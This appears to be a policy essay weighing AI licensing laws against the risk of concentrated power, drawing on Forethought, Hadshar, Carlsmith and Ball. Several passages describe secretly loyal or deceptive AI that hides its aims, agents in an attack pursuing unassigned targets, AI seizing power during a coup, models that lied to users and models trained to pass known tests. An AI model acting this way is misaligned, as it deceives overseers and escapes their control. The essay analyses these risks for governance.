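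But much of the gap in access exists without licensing. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep their best models' parameters private, and OpenAI reserves Astra's most advanced hacking skills for selected testers. Licensing would widen the gap only if it stopped someone else from building or publishing a comparable model. Publishing parameters wouldn't give everyone equal access either, because people need chips to run a model. If a company has 100,000 chips and a university laboratory has ten, the company can run 10,000 times as many copies of the same model.

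Howard also says that controls on models are bound to fail, because thieves can copy parameters and volunteers can train models together over the internet. If he is right, the licensed companies wouldn't keep their monopoly for long. He replies that governments, criminals and large companies would all get full access while ordinary people would not. That would be unfair and dangerous, but it differs from control by a few people, because those groups would have reasons to resist each other.

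He would regulate uses of AI and require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. He argues that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The Hugging Face attack makes that argument hard to defend, because it happened before any customer had used the model responsible. A regulator of uses would also have to examine what happens inside the developer.

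### Soldiers, engineers and officials who could refuse

Large projects need many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials to carry out orders. Forethought's researchers argue that AI could remove this check on power, and describe three ways it could help a small group take over a country.

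One risk is that military AI systems are openly loyal to a leader. During a crisis, an army might buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without anyone deciding which comes first when they conflict. The head of state could then order the robots to carry out a coup that human soldiers would refuse to join. The army wouldn't have to automate every unit, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stood aside.

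Another route to political power is through AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person. A chief executive could tell the AI systems doing his company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could do the same to its successors, and the government could eventually buy some for the army without knowing about their loyalty. In 2025, researchers could already train models to hide their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to discover.

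The third way is exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at hacking, designing weapons or planning political campaigns. A group with such a system might take control of military robots it doesn't own, or win power through an election that looks ordinary.

The number of developers matters much more in some of these cases than in others. A president could demand personally loyal AI even from ten competing suppliers. One might refuse, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, but another could take its place, as OpenAI did within hours. Secret loyalty is a much bigger danger with one dominant developer, because there might be nobody outside the company who knows enough to find it, and the army would have no comparable system to check it against. A sole developer would also have less commercial reason to share its best AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore think the risk is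 "significantly higher" with one frontier developer, though still serious with several.

Buying AI from several suppliers makes an army safer only if the loyal systems can stop a disloyal one from seizing power. Suppose that each supplier independently has a 10 per cent chance of selling the army a secretly disloyal system. With one supplier, there is a 10 per cent chance that all the army's AI is disloyal. With three, that chance falls to 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one system is disloyal rises to 27 per cent. If all three suppliers used the same developer's model to design their robots, having three might not reduce the chance that all the army's AI is disloyal.

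These scenarios require AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025, and most also require governments to give it control of weapons or important offices. They still matter for a licensing law passed now because Congress might find it hard to change the industry's structure later.

### Elections that decide very little

Hadshar describes less dramatic routes in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She expects power grabs, economic forces and what she calls epistemic interference to reinforce each other. Epistemic interference means anything that makes it harder for people to understand what is happening and act together in their own interests.

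The economic argument is that AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens' work. Healthy, educated people earn more and pay more tax, so even a selfish government now has a reason to look after them. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, a government would have less reason to please voters and more reason to please the companies.

In the extreme case, one company could come to produce more than the rest of the world combined. No company earned as much as 1 per cent of world output when Hadshar wrote the profile. A company that started at 1 per cent and doubled its output every year, while the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent a year, would reach that point in about seven years. Few companies of any size have kept up growth like that. As the company grew, suppliers would raise their prices, rivals would copy its methods, and governments would tax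 it. It would also have to keep its technological lead throughout, which is why Hadshar treats this possibility as speculative.

People can resist a loss of power only if they notice it. Companies may hide what their models can do, or events may move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. Many voters might also rely on AI advisers with a bias towards the companies that made them, whether or not anyone intended it. If five developers supplied these advisers, a user could compare their answers, but all five might give similarly slanted advice about taxes on AI companies. Competition therefore protects voters best on questions where the companies disagree.

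None of this requires one company to win. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that the new wealth might go to a whole sector. She described an America in which people still vote, but party insiders choose the candidates with the help of AI biased towards large technology companies. The candidates compete mainly over the size of state benefits, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. She compared the general situation to that in Russia, which holds elections but isn't democratic.

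Hadshar also said that if AI stopped improving, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, of a kind seen before. Her larger fear therefore depends on how soon AI can do nearly all human work, and experts' estimates of that vary greatly with how the question is worded. In the survey she cites, leading AI researchers gave AI a 50 per cent chance of being able to do every human task by 2047, but a 50 per cent chance of automating every occupation only by 2116.

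### Money in ordinary politics

Companies can also gain political power in familiar ways, without any great leap in technology. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, argue that the greatest risk from AI is already the wealth and political influence of the companies that make it. (Bruce Schneier is a security expert, and Nathan Sanders writes with him about AI and democracy.)

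One cited example is Saline township in Michigan, where officials voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the town of 3,000 people and got a settlement that let them build it. The case shows how much an expensive lawsuit can achieve against a small community, but not that AI companies are beyond the law. The developers got their way by using the law, and a large property developer might have done the same for a shopping centre.

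Their other main example is a Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress, where groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions on opposite sides of the argument over AI safety. Schneier and Sanders think both companies benefit when politicians argue about superintelligence instead of inequality, so they aren't reassured that the two seem to be checking each other. Wei and colleagues' interviews give this some support, since experts mentioned steering politicians' attention more often than any other form of industry influence. But Schneier and Sanders offer little evidence for their claim that the companies' interest in safety is mostly marketing.

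Having fewer companies makes lobbying easier. Suppose a proposed tax would cost the industry $10 billion. A monopolist would save $10 billion by defeating it, so it has a strong reason to spend heavily. Each of ten equal companies would save only $1 billion and might leave the lobbying to the others. A trade association can reduce this free-riding, and ten profitable companies would still have plenty of money for politics. Breaking up the leaders would therefore reduce their influence somewhat, but probably less than limits on political spending would.

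Schneier and Sanders recommend taxing AI computation, paying for campaigns with public money, letting states regulate AI, and building publicly controlled AI. A follow-up on Schneier on Security, *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), proposes remedies including stronger antitrust enforcement and a legal duty for companies to consider more than their main shareholders. Most of these measures would apply equally well to oil companies or banks. The economist Paul Krugman similarly argues that the high taxes and strong antitrust policy of the 1950s and 1960s would probably have contained the damage from AI. Because the United States is far more unequal in 2026 than it was then, he expects AI to do more harm now.

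### Monopolies without control, and control without monopolies

Krugman's comparison suggests that a company's political power depends as much on the country around it as on its market share. AT&T once ran nearly all of America's long-distance telephone service and most of its local service, and it had about a million employees. The Justice Department sued it in 1974. Ten years later AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, despite having excellent lawyers and the support of the Defense Department, which had objected that breaking up the network would threaten national security.

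An AI company might be harder to break up than AT&T. Telephone engineers could testify against their employer, and the government didn't need AT&T's help to work out what the network did. Officials would be in a weaker position if a developer's own AI did most of the company's work and the government needed that AI to understand the work.

Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, yet it needed the US government's permission to sell its H200 chips in China and spent months lobbying for it. Nvidia's market share didn't make it politically independent, and it gives any president who wants influence over the supply of AI chips one main company to pressure.

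China's registration system shows that a government can also control a competitive industry. More developers would not give Chinese citizens more say over what chatbots may tell them about politics.

### Why it might not happen

Generals, judges, politicians, rival companies and billionaires in other industries would all have reasons to stop an AI company from taking over, because they have a great deal of power to lose. Hadshar herself considers this one of the best reasons for optimism. A government can also cut off a data centre's electricity, and a company would need physical force to prevent that.

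The main difficulty with relying on these people is that they may act too slowly. Judge Lin took six months to rule on Anthropic's exclusion. If AI were progressing at nine times its recent speed, six months would bring four and a half years' worth of progress. Courts can issue temporary orders within days, but only once a judge knows that something is wrong.

The lead may be too short to matter. AI might reach a limit in skills such as persuasion, or improve AI research only slightly. In that case, today's gap of a few months would not grow, and any company that tried to dominate the others would soon face rivals with similar systems. Whether the lead will grow seems to me the most important uncertainty in the argument, because most of the extreme scenarios, unlike ordinary lobbying, require a large lead.

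People might also hesitate to use AI for a coup because the AI might not obey them. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents can pursue targets nobody had given them, so a coup leader would have reason to worry about giving them control of an army. But a leader could overestimate how obedient his systems were and attempt one anyway, especially if they had learned to appear loyal. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that a person attempting a coup would make it easy for disloyal AI to take power for itself, since he would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to control it.

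### How licensing would affect each stage

A licence could make some stages more likely and others less likely. The table lists limits on who may build AI separately from duties to disclose information and admit auditors. A law can impose those duties without limiting who may build AI.

| Stage | Effect of limiting entry | Effect of disclosure and audit |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a large lead | More likely, if the rule stops a developer that would have caught up | Slight, though governments learn of the lead sooner |
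| Keeping the best AI exclusive | More likely, if it leaves fewer independent developers or bans publication | Less likely, if auditors and legislators can use the AI or see who does |
| Replacing people who could refuse | Little direct effect | Less dangerous, if auditors can find secret loyalties |
| Taking over institutions | More likely, if institutions have fewer suppliers to choose from | Less likely, if courts and legislators get a warning in time |
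| Buying influence | Somewhat more likely, if fewer companies earn higher profits | Little, unless companies must also disclose political spending |

If the four stages had chances of 30, 50, 40 and 25 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be 1.5 per cent. A licence that raised the chance of a large lead to 40 per cent would raise the overall chance to 2 per cent. But if the same law also made companies share access with auditors and legislators, and so halved the chance of exclusive control, the overall chance would fall to 1 per cent. These figures are invented, and a president could skip the early stages by taking over AI that somebody else had built. The example still shows that critics can't establish that a licence increases the danger just by showing that it reduces the number of developers.

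Forethought's researchers suggest that regulators might require approval for certain dangerous projects, because dividing decisions between companies and governments makes it harder for either to act alone. They also warn that a leading developer could lobby for restrictions on its rivals, citing national security. Licensing could be used to divide decisions or to restrict rivals, depending on who had to apply and who could refuse. Hadshar adds in the 80,000 Hours profile that closer government oversight of companies might make a power grab by officials easier, the danger that critics of state control already see in licensing.

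Audits under the FRONTIER Act could miss a model that was secretly loyal to its developer's chief executive. The Act tells assessors to consider catastrophes such as a model escaping its developer's control, but this model would remain under the chief executive's control, so it could pass that test. To find such a loyalty, auditors would probably need to examine the model's training data, its training code and records of who had changed them. The Act's reports on models used inside large companies would help outsiders notice a growing lead, but they usually come only every three months. If AI progressed at nine times its recent speed, more than two years' worth of progress could happen between reports.

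Licensing developers would do very little about openly loyal military AI. Congress would have to deal with that through rules for the army, for example by requiring several suppliers and preventing any one person from commanding enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup.

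## Does the safety gained outweigh the concentration added?

A licensing law could make a catastrophic accident less likely and a seizure of power more likely. Such a law lowers the total expected harm if

fall in accident and misuse risk × harm of an accident or misuse > rise in power-concentration risk × harm of concentrated power.

Suppose a law cuts the chance of a catastrophic accident or misuse from 5 to 3 per cent, and raises the chance that a small group gains unchecked political power from 2 to 3 per cent. These figures are invented. The table uses 100 for the harm from the accident or misuse.

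| Harm of concentrated power | Expected harm without the law | Expected harm with the law | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 3 + 3 = 6 | The law |
| 200 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 3 + 6 = 9 | Neither |
| 300 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 3 + 9 = 12 | No law |

The law lowers the risk of an accident by two percentage points and raises the risk of concentrated power by one, so it is not worthwhile if concentrated power is more than twice as bad as the accident.

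Whether a permanent dictatorship over a large country would be twice as bad as an accident depends on what counts as an accident. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries. The dictatorship would be far more than twice as bad as that, but it might not be twice as bad as a pandemic that killed a billion people.

### One Western project or several

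The fullest discussion of this trade concerns a more drastic step than licensing. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask whether the United States should merge its leading developers into one project, or shut down all but the leader. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can.)

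A single project would end competition between American companies, but Hadshar and Davidson expect this to help less than it seems. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competing companies also have reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research.

Pooling American chips might lengthen the US lead over China, which would leave more time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own developers or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A project that politicians had set up to beat China would also be hard to pause.

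A single merged project would have fewer security systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would attract more serious attacks. Hadshar and Davidson think merging is more likely to keep a model from criminals than from China, which has more skill and would have a stronger motive to steal it.

They are more confident that merging would concentrate power. The project would bring the dangers of any sole developer, such as secret loyalties that outsiders would struggle to find. It would also work more closely with the government than any one of several companies could. A law could require it to let other companies adapt and sell its models, and could ban it from political lobbying. But those rules would last only as long as somebody could enforce them against the monopoly, because it would have no competitors to force it to keep selling.

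Their best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, though they call the question very unclear. The guess depends partly on their view that the risk from AI with the wrong aims is below 10 per cent, lower than many people estimate. They say they could be wrong if the government could secure only one project, if regulation failed to restrain competing companies, or if China didn't speed up.

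### One failure or one success

Readers raised a strong objection in the online discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* They argued that each project might build an AI that escapes human control, and that if one such AI could ruin everything, the world should have as few projects as possible.

One author replied that a single careful project might instead save everyone, by finding a reliable way to control AI and sharing it. If each project independently has a 40 per cent chance of solving the problem, five projects have a 92 per cent chance of success if one solution is enough for everybody, but only a 1 per cent chance if every project has to find its own. Projects that copied each other's methods would tend to succeed or fail together, which would bring both figures closer to 40 per cent.

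The author thought that one success would matter more for the next few years, but that one failure might matter more once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. The objector doubted that companies would hand valuable secrets to their competitors in either case.

Another commenter said that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one. An author answered that a national project might employ 1,000 people where three companies had employed 300, giving spies more people to recruit. The author also expected that the US government could protect two to five projects well.

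Some readers saw the slowness of a government project as an advantage because it would give safety researchers more time. One author accepted this as reasonable but preferred a deliberate slowdown to one caused by incompetence. The authors also agreed that one project would be easier to stop than several.

One reader would rather have almost any human group in charge than have humanity lose control to AI. An author replied that this wasn't obvious, and that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction. Two people could therefore agree on every probability in the calculation and still disagree about the law, because they disagree about how bad each outcome would be.

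In a later exchange, one of the authors had become more worried about racing. A reader had pointed out that companies were releasing models that lied to users, and that customers used them anyway. The author still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six. This later view is more relevant to licensing than the original conclusion, because a strict licence is more likely to leave two or three developers than one.

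### Licensing is a smaller step than merging

Licensing a handful of companies leaves them separate. Each keeps its own models, staff and customers, and has a reason to expose a rival that breaks the rules. Hadshar and Davidson don't think a rule counts as centralising just because it controls who may start a large training run, and they mention licensing above some level of risk as an option for governing several projects. One reader disagreed, saying development is already centralised if a central body decides who can train which models.

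That body could still have much less power than a single project. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith points out that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any or requiring them all to come from one company. An AI regulator could likewise say "stop" or "go" without having powerful AI of its own. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks it reasonable to ban the riskiest development until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. He worries much more about merging developers, or about one country using military superiority to hold back the others.

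A veto is still a considerable power, and the government's order did take Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline. But the power to stop a model doesn't necessarily let officials use it to run an army or replace the civil service.

Licensing also brings fewer of the safety benefits of merging into a single project. Three licensed companies would still compete, and each would still have models that could be stolen. Hadshar and Davidson's doubts about a single project therefore don't show that licensing is a bad idea, and supporters of licensing can't cite the advantages of a single project in its favor.

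A licensing law might make a later merger more or less likely. A government would find it easier to merge three companies than thirty. But a government that could already inspect and stop the companies would have less reason to take them over.

### A monopoly shared by several governments

Forethought has also published a case for more centralisation. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a project controlled by a coalition of democracies, with at least a short monopoly on developing AGI. Compared with regulated private companies, such a project might race less, have more time to deal with AI that doesn't do what people want, and protect its models better. But it might also abuse its power and innovate less, according to the note.

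The plan is based on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build the AI. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, every founder would have access to switches that could shut the centres down, and nobody could decrypt a model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

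The voting rules would restrain the United States less than these physical controls. With 52 per cent of the votes, it could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. But companies could buy shares without getting votes. If they bought all 23 per cent on offer, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 shares that carry votes, just over two-thirds. It would then need the support of only five of the other eight founders. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* doesn't require the founders' separate agreement, so under it the United States might be able to make even major decisions alone.

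The project would also act as a licensing authority. Under the draft treaty, member countries would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. The project, itself a developer, would therefore decide whether its potential rivals could compete, whereas Carlsmith's aviation comparison depends on keeping the regulator separate from the developers.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a reason to accept such an arrangement. If AI improved itself very quickly, whoever built AGI first might become a world government in practice, without anyone having chosen one. A company's board isn't designed to govern a country, let alone the world, and a single government might become a dictatorship, whereas several democratic governments could restrain each other. The note argues that the possibility of a world government makes it more attractive to involve several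 democracies and to make the arrangement temporary, with a date for renegotiating it. It doesn't claim that these features are best overall.

The case for a monopoly is weaker if progress is slower. The international proposal's author later became more hesitant about it, partly because they came to expect a smaller sudden jump in AI research. They also thought it more likely that companies would solve the problem of controlling AI for ordinary commercial reasons. Either change would reduce the safety gained from a monopoly, though a smaller jump would also make the monopoly less dangerous.

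### The objection to having the power at all

Some critics think creating so much power would be wrong even if nobody abused it, because everyone outside a single successful AGI project would live at its mercy. On this view, even a kind project would wrong the rest of the world, much as a kind master still wrongs a slave. These critics also compare such a project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which lets its owner dominate everyone else and corrupts people who mean well.

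The comparison also suggests how power might corrupt. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others who can criticise them, refuse to help them or stop them. A project that no longer needed anyone else would lose those restraints and would attract people who wanted power for its own sake.

This warning is deliberately one-sided, and a single project might still be the best choice available. But anyone who accepts the warning has to weigh a drawback that arises whenever the project succeeds, even if no dictator follows. The drawback would be smaller with several projects, provided they didn't act together, and smaller still if courts and elected governments could overrule them.

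### Why nobody can fill in the figures

Nobody has good estimates for any part of the calculation. Neither an AI catastrophe on this scale nor a coup using advanced AI has happened, so researchers have no past cases to count. The studies of drugs, devices and websites measured delays and lost competitors, not the chance of a dictatorship.

Modest uncertainty about the two risks can change the answer. Suppose that a licensing law could lower the risk of an accident by 0.5 to 4 percentage points and raise the risk of concentrated power by 0.25 to 2 points. With the least favourable figures, the law is worthwhile only if concentrated power is less than a quarter as bad as an accident, while with the most favourable ones it is worthwhile even if concentrated power is fifteen times as bad.

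The risks also affect each other, because a person can use AI to seize power only if the AI obeys. If there were a 4 per cent chance that somebody attempts a coup with AI, and a 50 per cent chance that the AI works as intended, the chance of a successful coup would be 2 per cent. If safety research then raised the AI's reliability to 75 per cent, the chance of a successful coup would rise to 3 per cent, the same rise as in the table, with no change in the number of developers.

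Fierce competition can lead a company to skip tests for dangerous faults, and it can also give a chief executive an excuse to skip checks on who controls the AI. Slowing the race could reduce both risks. Carlsmith similarly argues that slower development might give courts and legislatures time to adapt before AI weakened them. If these effects were large enough, a licensing law would improve safety and also reduce the concentration of power, so there would be no trade-off between the two.

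Concentration can also make accidents more likely, because a company with few competitors has fewer outsiders who understand its systems well enough to notice a fault. Simply subtracting one risk from the other would miss these connections. It would be better to compare whole scenarios, such as three companies under a strong regulator with six under a weak one. Hadshar and Davidson think the choice between one project and several matters less than the difference between good and bad versions of each.

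### Would a ban avoid the choice?

Some of the people who fear AI most would ban both companies and governments from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If the ban worked, it would reduce both the safety risk and the concentration risk, because nobody could lose control of such a system or use it to rule.

*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from the website of the pro-ban book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says governments already have this kind of power and use it against chemical weapons. It argues that a ban introduced now could leave ordinary people alone, because the most advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*, in Persuasion, likewise says inspectors could enforce an international ban by watching the industry that supplies AI developers.

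But whoever enforced the ban would need great power too. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes an international body that would monitor AI development, ban large training runs and restrict research. He considers penalties that include sanctions and destroying a violator's infrastructure. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, accepts that monitoring and strict enforcement would be necessary. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* said that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even that might fail. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, since a ban would stop its work.

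The longer a ban lasted, the more intrusive its enforcer would have to be. Carlsmith calculates that if the computation needed for a given result kept halving about every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of the leading developer's computing power at the start of a ban could match the leader's pre-ban results in a little over two years. A project with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half years. These efficiency gains would probably slow during a ban, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but inspectors would still have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

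Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could prevent dangerous development for at least a few years by controlling chips. Stopping research into better methods would be much harder, because it can happen in any office, and he finds the surveillance needed to be sure of stopping it "extremely scary in itself". So a ban lasting a few years seems possible with limited enforcement, but one lasting decades might create the kind of unchecked authority it was meant to prevent.

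Enforcing the ban might take less force if governments shared the fear behind it. In an example from Carlsmith, the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both hold back. A country that expects its rival to rush ahead has a reason to rush too. But if it expects the rival to wait, rushing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, so it has a strong reason to wait as well. This reasoning wouldn't restrain a government that thinks the danger is imaginary, which is the kind of government an enforcer would most need to stop.

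A ban would also leave the power of existing companies in place, and AI well short of superintelligence might be enough for some seizures of power. If the ban allowed exceptions once researchers had made AI safer, the questions of who may build the most capable AI and who decides would return. Carlsmith expects agreeing on which projects qualify to be especially hard between the United States and China, because neither would trust an international inspector with its technical secrets.

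## Ways to regulate frontier AI while limiting concentration

Unless frontier AI is permanently banned, someone will build the most capable systems and someone will decide whether they are safe. Several proposals try to limit how much established companies, and officials who want favours from them, can gain from that decision. Most of these proposals give up some safety, and a few move power from companies to the government instead of reducing it.

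### Duties that rise with size and capability

A law can start with light duties and add heavier ones as a developer grows, which spares newcomers most fixed costs. A proposal from Dartmouth's Rockefeller Center (2026) would require transparency for low-risk systems, audits and human oversight for higher-impact ones, and a review board's approval before anyone deploys the riskiest. It would regulate deployment but not development, so it would not have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

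Each tier's threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Suppose complying with the duties above a threshold costs $20 million. A developer that expects a slightly larger model to earn an extra $15 million will keep the model small. If the law instead added the duties in four steps of $5 million, the same developer would cross the first one. Smaller steps distort decisions less, but they make the law more complicated. A size threshold can also miss dangerous models, because a developer below it may have found a more efficient method and built a model just as dangerous as its larger rivals'.

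The test for which developers are covered can matter more than the number of tiers. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act required a safety framework from developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The July bill sets thresholds of $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending would not have needed a framework under the June draft but would need one under the July bill.

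Ball would regulate companies instead of models. Developers adjust their models almost weekly, and he points out that thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared failed to cover some that were plainly at the frontier. Company-wide rules also cover models used only internally, and don't require a new clearance for every update. But they could miss a newcomer whose first model is dangerous, and a regulator that supervises only four companies may grow close to them.

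### Thresholds that can move both ways

A compute threshold goes out of date whether or not anyone changes it. Suppose a dangerous capability requires 10²⁶ FLOP today, and better algorithms halve the requirement every eight months. In two years it would require only 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the law's threshold also started at 10²⁶ FLOP but rose fourfold a year to keep up with the largest training runs, it would reach 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same two years. A developer could then produce the dangerous model with less than a hundredth of the computation that triggers the law. Lowering the threshold to match the falling requirement would instead bring smaller developers under the law every year.

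A set procedure can stop incumbents or officials from settling this conflict in private, though no formula removes it. The regulator could review the threshold on a fixed date, publish its evidence, and raise or lower the threshold with a year's notice. The notice would spare investors some of the uncertainty that the GDPR seems to have caused, but a dangerous method could spread during that year.

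Start-ups would probably prefer the FRONTIER Act's rule that officials may raise thresholds but not lower them. A compromise would let officials lower them only when tests have demonstrated a specific danger, and only for the duties that address that danger.

### Liability in place of permission

In 2023, Senator Hawley suggested letting people injured by AI sue. This would require no licensing authority, so no official could keep out a newcomer or punish a critic by withholding a license. Courts could also adapt the law to harms as they occur, so legislators would not have to predict them.

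However, the threat of a lawsuit has little effect on a company that couldn't pay the damages. Suppose a $5 million precaution would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 to 0.5 per cent. A rich developer would take the precaution because it would save $50 million in expected damages. A start-up with $200 million can't lose more than that, so it would save only $1 million and might not bother. The law could require insurance, but even with the precaution a fair premium would be $50 million a year, more than twice the $20 million compliance cost in the earlier examples. Insurance could therefore keep out more newcomers than a licence, although the premium would at least reflect the danger.

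Ball accepts that a developer should be liable if its own model escapes during testing and defrauds people, but he objects to making developers pay whenever a customer misuses a model. He argues that fraud victims can't sue the telephone company, and that people can do far more with intelligence than with a telephone. He also argues that plaintiffs would pursue whoever had the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however little it had contributed.

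Ball expects any liability rule to work almost like strict liability for open-weight developers, who would have to pay however careful they had been, because a plaintiff could always say that a closed model would have been safer. He adds that lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. Only about half of the money awarded reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent in the US government's scheme for vaccine injuries.

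These are good reasons not to rely on liability alone. The bigger problem is that compensation can't undo a catastrophe, and no company could cover the damage from a pandemic. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants liability rules combined with mandatory incident reporting and government power to halt dangerous models.

### Ball's market in private regulators

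Ball's 2025 paper makes the fullest case for certified private bodies. A government commission would license several organisations to write safety standards and check developers against them. Developers could choose whether to join and which organisation to use. Each developer that joined would face a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue it over harm that a customer caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

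The commission would include the heads of technical agencies and members appointed by Congress and the President. It could investigate the private regulators and revoke their licences, but it would have no broad power to make rules. This would limit the political control that critics of licensing fear, because officials would never rule on a particular model. A developer that disliked one private regulator could switch to another or opt out of private regulation.

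Ball worries more about other interest groups capturing a central regulator than about AI companies doing so. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies have reasons to slow AI that competes with them, and a single agency would give them one place to lobby. He also doubts that Congress would pay for a good agency. The bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has bipartisan support, yet it is underfunded and uses outdated computers.

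Competition among private regulators could also help developers that don't resemble the leaders. One regulator might specialise in open-weight models and write standards that their developers can meet. That would remove some of the advantage incumbents get when standards are based on their methods.

Developers could choose the most lenient regulator. To discourage this, Ball proposes that if the commission revokes a private regulator's licence for negligence, every developer that regulator certified loses its protection from lawsuits. This gives a careful company a reason to avoid a regulator with careless clients.

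The threat of revocation deters a developer from choosing a lenient regulator only if the expected loss exceeds the savings. Suppose a lenient regulator saves a developer $30 million a year, and losing the protection would cost it $500 million. The lenient choice pays if the yearly chance of revocation is below 6 per cent. If each client independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a revocation, the total chance is about 4 per cent with four clients and nearly 10 per cent with ten. In this example, the threat would deter a developer from joining a lenient regulator with ten clients but not one with four, and the frontier has only three or four companies. The commission might also hesitate to revoke the licence of a regulator with ten important clients, because that would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once.

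The option to stay out creates another gap. A start-up with few assets gains little from protection against lawsuits, so it has less reason to join than a rich company does. If large customers insisted on a certificate, the voluntary scheme could still become a barrier to entry. Ball expects a certificate's effect on a company's reputation to matter more than an ordinary fine. The FRONTIER Act removes the option to stay out for the largest developers by making assessment compulsory.

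Ball suggests ways to limit certified developers' protection from liability. The protection could stop at $500 million of property damage or at a certain number of deaths, or it could only require courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Limited protection seems better than full protection, which would weaken a developer's incentive to prevent the worst misuse. To keep the private regulators independent, Ball suggests the law could require their staff to sell shares in AI companies and limit how many come from the industry.

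Supporters of private verification want the government to have a stronger role than Ball gave the commission. Fathom (2026), the non-profit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the paper, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but asked for more government powers to make companies fix weaknesses early.

Other critics object to the timing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that neither the methods for evaluating models nor a network of certified assessors exists yet. If Congress overrode state laws first and built the assessment system later, some risks would go unsupervised in the meantime. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called the June draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" because it would block state laws on developing AI models. Congress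 could avoid the gap by leaving state laws in force until enough assessors were licensed.

### Public money for assessments

The government could also stop developers from picking a lenient assessor by choosing the assessor as well as paying it. Ball would object that this removes the competition that encourages assessors to improve their methods. The government could preserve some of that competition by giving more work to the assessors that found the most real faults.

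The June draft would have provided some of the money by authorising $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The centre could also have charged fees to verifiers and large developers, and paid scarce experts above the normal federal scale. If one thorough assessment cost $20 million, a year's funding would pay for five. A budget cut would delay newcomers or leave some models untested, so the law should guarantee the money for several years.

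### Deadlines, published criteria and appeals

Approving a model automatically if the agency doesn't respond by a deadline protects newcomers from delay, but some models may go unexamined. If the agency can review ten models in a quarter and receives fourteen, four will go on sale unchecked, and a developer with something to hide might apply when the agency is busiest.

Officials might also refuse all unfinished applications just before the deadline. The law could require written reasons for a refusal and allow one short extension. It could also limit automatic approval to models that had already passed an independent assessment, which would keep most of the benefit for newcomers without approving untested models.

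Published criteria make it harder for officials to favour friends, but they can encourage developers to do only the minimum. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that regulation can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies meet instead of competing to exceed it. Developers could also train a model to pass a known test. The regulator can reduce that risk by publishing the pass mark and the kinds of harm it tests for while keeping the questions secret.

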